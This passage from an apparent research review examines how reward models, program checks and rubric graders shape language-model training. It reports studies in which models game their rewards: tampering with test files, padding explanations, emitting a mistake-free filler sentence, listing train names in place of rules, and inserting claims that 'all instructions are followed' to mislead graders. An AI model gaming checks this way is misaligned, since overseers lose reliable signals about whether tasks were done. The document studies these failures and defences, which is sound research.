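One of the 14 "unchanged" results also includes a serious failure. With the reward model Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, accuracy on competition mathematics averaged 51.6% after training on the raw scores and 33.4% after training on the clustered ones. One of the three clustered runs answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The comparison counts as unchanged because this run raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points. Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure, but it didn't prevent it.

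### A task with a computable true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. This makes it possible to measure how far each training answer's score was from its true reward, which the experiments above can't do. In the task, a gate, which is a short list of rules, allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains passwords. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads the rules, the case and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

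There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can try them all and find which features settled a decision. It then compares these with the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of a complete set of reasons that the explanation includes. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision,

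true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, an explanation that cites eight features when only three mattered has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so it earns 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same starting model on this exact reward and on several degraded versions of it. They then measured the true reward on 96 cases from gates absent from training. The starting model scored 0.731 on these cases. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

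| Reward used in training | What it checks | Selection error | Final true reward | Empty updates out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Whether the explanation cites the right features and no others | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Coarse taxonomy | The same, but related features count as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | The same, but a language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
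| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | Whether it includes the right features, ignoring extras | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | How far the cited features determine the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

Selection error is the probability that a reward prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it on texts they built to cite particular features, so the measurement doesn't depend on any trained policy. They made the measurements in the table after these training runs.

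The coarse taxonomy doesn't distinguish some features from each other, but it rarely reverses the order of two explanations, and it worked almost as well as the exact reward. The outcome-only reward was coarse in a more damaging way because almost every explanation stated the right decision. The scores within nearly every group were therefore identical, and 137 of the 150 updates were empty. The final score of 0.714 was within one standard error of the starting score.

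The sufficiency reward is much more detailed than the outcome-only reward, but it led to lower true reward. An explanation that cites every feature always determines the decision, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, which averaged 7.5 and 8.6 cited features at the end of the two runs. The recall-only reward has the same weakness. In this experiment, the number of reward levels mattered less than whether the policy could raise its score by doing something the reward ignored.

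### Why overrating did more harm

Rewards that overrated explanations on average did more damage than rewards that underrated them, even at a similar selection error. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to 13 training runs:

lost true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of updates that weren't empty

The loss is the shortfall compared with training on the exact reward. The coefficient β was 1.81 for rewards that overrate and 0.77 for rewards that underrate. In the first sufficiency run, about 55% of updates had a signal, so the formula gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.55, or about 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20.

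If a reward overrates bad behaviour and the policy finds that behaviour, training can reinforce it. Underrating good behaviour mostly weakens the signal, as random noise did in some of these runs. The language-model judge slightly underrated explanations on average but usually ranked them correctly, which may be why it did no measurable harm in its single run.

The size of the effect didn't replicate. The researchers rebuilt their training program with different software and tried two models, several starting points and different numerical precisions. Training on the sufficiency reward lowered true reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations the researchers tested, including the number of trainable parameters and the length of training,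 explained the difference.

Overrating again did more harm than underrating, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. One new outcome-only run kept a training score near the maximum but also lost 0.094, about as much as the sufficiency run with the same settings, so a policy can drift even when its reward usually gives no signal.

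### When the standard rises

The theory behind clustering treats all good answers as equal, an assumption that fails if people later want answers that are more than good enough. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that draws a box around the main object in a photograph.

They measure quality by dividing the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box by the total area the two cover, which gives a score from 0 to 1. A drawn box that is the right size and 100 pixels wide scores above 0.5 when it is up to 33 pixels too far to one side, above 0.75 up to 14 pixels, and above 0.9 up to 5 pixels.

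The researchers trained policies on a pass mark of 0.5, a pass mark of 0.75 and the continuous score, then measured how many of each policy's boxes met three standards.

| Reward used in training | Boxes above 0.5 | Boxes above 0.75 | Boxes above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.5 | About 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | About 78% | About 63% | 24% |
| Continuous score | About 78% | About 63% | About 39% |

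At the loosest standard, the three rewards look equally good. The coarse rewards do worse only when the standard is stricter than the pass mark used in training. Drawing more boxes per photograph during training didn't fix this, because a box that barely passes still gets the same reward as a perfect one.

The training method doesn't explain the difference. The pass-or-fail runs maximized the log probability of passing, while the continuous run maximized the average of that log probability over every possible pass mark. The two methods are identical when the reward is pass-or-fail.

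This is the clearest evidence for a rich reward, but the continuous score here was also correct. A reward model trained on rough judgements might not distinguish a box that scores 0.8 from one that scores 0.9, and its extra levels would then add nothing useful.

A correct and detailed reward helps only if the learning algorithm uses the detail. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained a language model to make programs run faster. A program with wrong output earned 0, and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speed-up, so an exact copy of the original earned 1. At the start, only 2.1% of the model's programs were both correct and faster. With GRPO, the model soon learned to copy its input, so over 98% of its programs were correct and its average reward was just below 1.

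The researchers' own method gives more weight to score levels that few answers reach. If one answer in 16 reaches a level, that level counts 16 times as much as one that all 16 reach. This method raised the average reward to 2.92, although more of the programs were wrong. Copying was the easiest strategy to learn, but the higher reward shows that it was not the best, even by the ordinary average.

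### Scoring steps instead of answers

Developers can also make a reward finer by scoring each step (a process reward) instead of only the final answer (an outcome reward). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model trained on step labels was better at picking correct mathematical solutions than one trained on final answers. The advantage also held on recent science and mathematics exams that were not in the training data. This was early evidence that a richer reward can transfer better, but the experiments used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy.

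Training a policy puts a process reward under much more optimization pressure. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with scores from a process reward model as the only reward. With one of the Skywork reward models, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

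With a process reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. This model scores each step of a solution on whether it contains mistakes, and the solution's reward is its lowest step score. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which received the maximum reward because it contains no mistakes.

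To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording usually changed a larger Skywork model's scores by less than 0.1. A reward model can thus seem insensitive to style until a policy learns which style scores well. This comparison is weaker because the two reward models differ in size.

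The experiment didn't include a policy trained on final answers. Such a policy might not have learned much either, since a model this weak rarely solves an AIME problem and most groups would contain only wrong answers. The results therefore show that a process reward can fail badly under optimization, but not that an outcome reward would have produced a model that was better at math.

### How far apart the scores are

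A reward also has to distinguish the answers that a policy currently gives. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. They proved a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

training time ≥ constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

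If all likely answers have almost the same score, learning is slow even if the reward ranks them perfectly.

Training on a coarse reward isn't always slow. If a policy passes a check with probability p, the reward variance is p × (1 − p). At a pass rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for any reward between 0 and 1. At 1%, it is about 0.01, and the lower limit on training time is almost three times as long as at 50%. A continuous reward that scores every likely answer between 0.50 and 0.52 has a variance of at most 0.0001, so a policy may learn more slowly from it than from the check at either pass rate.

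Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies with higher variance. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

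High reward variance therefore speeds up early learning but does not make a reward safe to optimize. Viswanathan and colleagues add that the source of the variance matters. Skywork V1's scores for the four correct Wimbledon answers have a variance of about 65, and none of it reflects a difference in quality.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one starting policy to another, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely answers well but give another policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. A developer who replaces the policy may therefore need a different reward model, even if the task and the desired behaviour stay the same.

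### Optimization pressure and changed conditions

All the training experiments here involve policy-induced shift, but few also change the inputs or the standard. Viswanathan and colleagues started all their policies from one 8-billion-parameter model and trained them on prompts of the same kinds as the test questions. They showed that clustering can reduce overoptimization, but not that it helps on unfamiliar prompts. Razin and colleagues also used similar prompts for training and testing, and studied the speed of learning.

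The box-drawing experiment tests a changed standard, since it varies only the detail of the reward and then scores every policy by stricter rules, but it uses the same kind of photographs throughout. None of these studies varies the number of levels in a learned reward and then tests the policies on a new kind of task. Researchers could do this by training some policies on raw scores for English essays and others on clustered scores, then comparing the policies on legal letters.

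Other experiments tested whether an exploit carries over to new inputs. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 word fragments that would raise a process reward model's scores when added to flawed solutions. They searched using eight solutions to 2024 problems and tested the result on eight solutions to 2025 problems. On the new problems, the added text raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It raised a larger Skywork model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38, and a similar attack slightly lowered the Qwen model's score. An exploit can therefore carry over to new problems, but with so few solutions and models, it is hard to say how often.

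Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained policies on five unseen sets of real access rules from public software. The policy trained on the sufficiency reward still padded its explanations. It included 96.5% of the relevant features, compared with 80% for the untrained model, but only about 70% of the features it cited were relevant.

This policy nevertheless had the highest overall score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two policies trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error, but the padding clearly no longer showed in the score. This is probably because most of the real rules involve fewer features than the training gates, and a larger share of those features matter, so citing all of them lowers precision only slightly. The program still calculated the score exactly, but the same formula that had penalized padding before barely penalized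 it in the new setting.

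## Program checks as rewards: tolerance of noise and exposure to exploits

When developers train language models on mathematics and code, they usually base the reward on a program that checks the answer. DeepSeek-AI did this for R1-Zero to avoid reward hacking, and because retraining a learned reward model would take more computing power and complicate the training process. A fixed program needs no retraining, and the tone of an answer doesn't affect the program's result.

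A check can still pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Some find that they only slow training, and that any exploits were already present in the starting model. Others find that training steers the model toward the errors and makes them far more common.

### Errors that cancel out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the main evidence for tolerance of noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they inverted the results for a whole group of answers with probability p, making a new random draw each time. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

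Inverting a group's results reverses every advantage in it, so if each group is inverted with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 20%, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Late in training, scores were within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the data are also consistent with a loss of almost three points at 20% noise. At 40% noise, the peak score fell from 0.900 to 0.817.

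An exploratory grid varied the two kinds of error separately. These are some of its peak scores:

| False negatives | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

A pass is informative only if correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. The difference between the two pass rates is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.9 in the top left cell and zero in the bottom right. When both error rates are 50%, right and wrong answers both pass half the time, so the result gives no information about correctness.

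Yet the model reached 0.781 with this coin toss, up from 0.487 before training, probably because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward intact, a penalty of 0.25 points for answers without a code block. Early answers often ran out of space, so a model could raise its score just by learning to finish. The grid also used a single random seed, whereas in the main experiment 50% noise gave an average peak of only 0.599 over four seeds.

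The grid can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two error rates leaves the updates almost unchanged. Its errors also differ from those of a real test suite, which repeats the same mistakes. When the researchers replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model judge that predicted the test results, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871.

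### Gains that a check didn't cause

A model can improve under a bad reward because training brings out abilities it already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards could greatly improve Qwen models' results on MATH-500. They traced the gain to GRPO's cap on the size of each update, which favours answers the model already tends to give. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang disputed the wider claim that noise is harmless, finding that performance collapsed when they trained models on randomized answers.

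A fair test therefore compares a check with random rewards, as Bottman and Oblomkov did in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). They studied the problem that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Suppose a model that judges programs earns b points for answering "correct", which no test can confirm, and r points for answering "buggy" with an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always earns b points. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, the honest answer earns more on average only when p × r exceeds b. At p = 0.77, a working counterexample has to earn at least 1.3 times as many points as a false "correct".

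Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. They used logic puzzles as a stand-in for code and set p × r at 95% of b, so bluffing initially had a slightly higher expected reward. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because the model got better at producing valid evidence. All four runs with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

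The checker and the lottery had the same expected payoff at the start, so expected payoff didn't determine the result. Raising the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

### Errors that repeat

Random errors cancel out over many updates, but a repeated error rewards the same behaviour every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models to add and subtract long decimals. Training with an exact check raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then built particular errors into the check.

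| Error in the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Passes answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero |

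False negatives mostly delayed learning, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Even when a check failed every answer in English, both models still learned. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive text that misled the language detector.

The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. "Certainly" came with ordinary step-by-step working, while "python" came with code followed by made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that the exact check would give to answers containing the keyword.

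Suppose four of eight answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If "Certainly" appears in three right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.5, while "python", appearing in one right answer and three wrong ones, has −0.5. In tests of many three-token triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and common triggers with a positive one tended to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared.

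A check's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the results. When the researchers restricted the check that passed answers close to the right one, so that it accepted near misses on only one side (either too high or too low), it made fewer mistakes but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

Using the exact check once every ten steps mostly eliminated the early plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

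### Passing without doing the task

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, but models also find unintended weaknesses in checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains heading east or west and asked them for a general rule, such as "a train heads east if it has a red car". The check tested only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

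The researchers detected such lists by renaming every train and rechecking each answer, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list fails. Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the original check, and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort.

Models that the researchers believed had no training on program checks gave none. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models and because two Olmo 3 models trained on program checks also gave none. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, gave 13.

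Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original check and the other with the renamed trains. With the original check, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. With the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. The second check is better because it covers what the designers wanted, a rule that doesn't depend on names, even though it grades no more finely than the original.

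*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a more blatant exploit, which developers have also documented in production training. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle and a file of tests, and can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that the tests pass. A separate program, not used in training, checks whether the model really solved the puzzle.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning on the test results, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the tests, but this filter couldn't remove answers that passed by tampering, which made up about 190 of the total (1.2%).

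The models almost never tampered after imitation training. After reinforcement learning, two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, tampered in over 96% of final evaluations and became worse at solving the puzzles honestly. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation but still almost never tampered, so a few bad examples don't lead every model to tamper.

### Weak tests in real use

Real test suites often have gaps. An audit by Rajan (2026) of two public collections of coding tasks found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong patch. These figures are shares of tasks, so they don't measure how often the tests accept a wrong patch. The audit also doesn't show what happens when a model trains on such tests.

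Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of tests as rewards on 250 MBPP tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and otherwise identical runs used a stronger set with about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the models trained on the stronger tests solved only 0.2 percentage points more of the held-out tasks, and the upper end of the uncertainty range was 0.75 points.

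The original tests rewarded some bad programs, which inflated the training score by about 8 points. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, 48% were actually wrong, and the rest failed because of problems with the tests themselves. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of mistaken reward the model later received on each task.

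The tests in this experiment made the same errors every time, yet did little measurable damage. This rules out the simplest way to reconcile the two accounts, which is that random errors are harmless and repeated errors are harmful. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models or longer training might give a different result.

### Why some errors spread and others fade

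In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose that the outcome depends on how widely the same wrong answer earns a reward. Because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training that rewards a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others too. Each prompt where that answer earns no reward lowers its probability again.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a particular wrong answer on every prompt, and the checks accept that answer on 30% of prompts. If the model's overall pass rate is 20%, the answer's advantage is 0.8 where it passes and −0.2 where it fails, before any division by the standard deviation. The average advantage is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10, so training makes the answer more likely. Once the pass rate reaches 60%, the average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.30, and training makes the answer less likely. In this simple case,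 the average advantage equals the share of prompts on which the checks accept the answer minus the pass rate.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, using a network small enough that they could track the probability of every possible answer. The check accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers before training. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem and rose to 16.0% when it was the same for all of them. The check's false positive rate was the same in both cases.

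The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, which supports the explanation. The increase to 16.0% is less certain, because one of the ten runs collapsed and the median was 11%. But with three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

This account fits most of the other experiments. The noise that Plesner and colleagues added favoured no particular wrong answer, and the wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly specific to one task, whereas listing the trains, tampering with the tests and writing "python" work on every task. But a policy also has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it, which may be why six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the test results didn't learn to tamper.

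Moya and colleagues show how far an exploit can spread when it is available in every prompt. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits, so the model could always pass by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failures.

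If training only removed answers that failed the check, as it does in the ideal case with a KL penalty, about half of the remaining answers would be correct. In the experiment, 99.4% of answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues then audited a random quarter of the answers that passed. From the exploits they found, they estimated which change to the parameters would make exploits less likely. They removed the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate and added the rest to each update. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, almost as high as the 97.2% from auditing every answer that passed.

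Accuracy also depends on which of a check's errors developers fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts.

### Combining a check with a learned score

Instead of auditing answers, developers can add a learned score that notices what the check misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did this with a discriminator, a network trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers. They kept training it alongside the policy and multiplied its output by the result of the check:

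reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × probability that it is a demonstration

The researchers tested the method on Countdown-Code, using demonstrations by o4-mini, 10% of which involved tampering. A policy trained on the check alone tampered in more than 96% of cases, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on the true reward.

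The method can work with imperfect demonstrations because the discriminator compares how often a behavior appears in the demonstrations and in the policy's passing answers. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations involve tampering, compared with 90% of the policy's passing answers. An ideal discriminator gives a tampered answer a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 probability of being a demonstration, and an honest one 0.9. The reward multiplies this probability by the check's score, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tampering that always passes therefore earns 0.1, while an honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time earns 0.18 on average. Adding the two scores would give both strategies an average of 1.1. In the experiment, adding them did substantially worse than multiplying.

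An ideal discriminator would start to favour tampering if it fell below 10% of the policy's passing answers, because tampering would then be more common in the demonstrations than in those answers. The measured tampering rate was lower than this calculation predicts, but demonstrations with more tampering would presumably give less protection.

Neither part of the reward was enough by itself. A policy trained only on the discriminator's score rarely tampered but hardly improved at the puzzles. The discriminator can also learn to rely on irrelevant features. When the researchers trained it on the full text of stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. They got better results by giving it summaries instead.

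Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar weakness in checks for instructions such as "include exactly five numbers". These checks ignore whether the answer addresses the user's request. Across five models, training on these checks raised the share of answers that met the instructions from 27% to 45%, but a language model's rating of the answers' quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

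Their remedy adds a second score, the probability that the starting model gives to an answer when it sees only the request. Before training, the starting model writes one answer with the extra instructions and one without, and their probabilities usually form the lower and upper limits of a range. An answer that meets at least one instruction earns a small bonus if its probability is within the range. An answer above the range earns nothing, because rewarding high probability without a limit encouraged repetitive text. With this addition, 35% of answers met the instructions, and their average quality was 4.6.

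### Tests on different tasks

Egashira, Li, Moya, Damani and their colleagues tested their policies on the same kinds of tasks used in training, so their results concern policy-induced shift and provide little evidence about new inputs. Plesner and colleagues included one small test on a different selection of problems, training on 250 graduate-level science questions and testing on a separate set of 198. The peak score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, but each result came from a single run. Zhang also tested on a second set of Python problems, HumanEval+.

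Across all the models, Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the train puzzles and 458 in the harder half. This agrees with the theoretical example in which the correct share of passing answers fell from 95% to 9% as tasks became harder. Khalifa and colleagues moved their trained models to ordinary programming problems and report that the cheating carried over, although the models could no longer use exactly the same trick.

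Yoon and colleagues give the most direct comparison, on different tasks, of a program check alone with a reward that combines the check and a probability score. They tested five models on three other instruction-following benchmarks, which use written criteria instead of program checks. Across the benchmarks' nine measures, models trained only on the check beat their starting versions in 14 of 45 comparisons, while those trained on the combined reward did so in 40.

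## Rubrics and written principles: detail supplied in words

A program can check whether an answer contains five numbers, but not whether it gives sound medical advice. For tasks like this, developers can list what a good answer needs and have a language model check each answer against the list. A written list is easy to read and edit, whereas a preference model's criteria are hidden in its parameters. But the language model still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion, so some guesswork remains.

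### From criteria to a score

A rubric gives each prompt its own criteria, each with a weight. A language model, the grader, marks every criterion as met or not met, and the usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a criterion describes something undesirable, an answer earns that criterion's weight by avoiding it. A stricter rule gives 1 point if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

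*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric has seven criteria, including that the hikes are listed from shortest to longest and that each trail name is bold, italic and underlined. One answer met the other six criteria, but its trail names were only bold. With equal weights, it scores 6/7, or 0.86, under the fractional rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. If the formatting criterion has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 3, the fractional score rises to 18/19, or 0.95, but the all-or-nothing score is still 0.

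The all-or-nothing reward has only two levels, but it uses the same criteria and grader as the fractional reward. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of the number of levels. He et al. made this comparison with Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion on their benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Single complex request | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | Developer's standing instructions | Average |
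|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

He et al. found that the all-or-nothing reward did best overall, but the benchmark also gives no partial credit, which favours that reward. The fractional reward did 8 points better on instructions from earlier in a conversation. The paper lists an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that reward's three scores average 52.8.

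He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may pass on more of the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader judges each of seven criteria correctly 90% of the time, independently. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a perfect answer passes 48% of the time, and an answer that misses one criterion passes 5% of the time. Most errors are then false negatives, which mainly slowed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The rule doesn't reduce false positives if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

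### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

Early in training, the policy trained by He and colleagues learned to mislead the grader by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments. Developers can thus forbid an exploit in a sentence, without collecting thousands of new comparisons, but only after they have spotted it.

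Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways a rubric reward can fail. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then graded the same answers on the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the grader.

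Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

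The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. Splitting compound criteria would presumably prevent some of these errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising long after that peak.

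To find gaps in the rubrics, the panel compared answers from the trained and original policies, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

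This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. If a rubric lists ten facts, a short, accurate answer that includes six earns 0.6, while a rambling answer that includes nine among several false claims earns 0.9. Even a perfect grader would give these scores, so replacing the grader can't solve the problem.

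Across the four runs, the strong grader cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining decline fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of what happens when a reward leaves out something people value. By contrast, Arunkumar and colleagues' language-model judge caused no measurable harm in a task where the reward also penalized irrelevant content.

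Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline, since they didn't train on rebalanced rubrics and ran each setting only once. The panel's members may also share a dislike of long answers. The imbalance isn't limited to machine-written rubrics, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of something. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

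### How policies find a grader's bias

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a grader one at a time:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature

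The feature was certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the bias, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the policy may never have produced the feature often enough to learn that it was rewarded.

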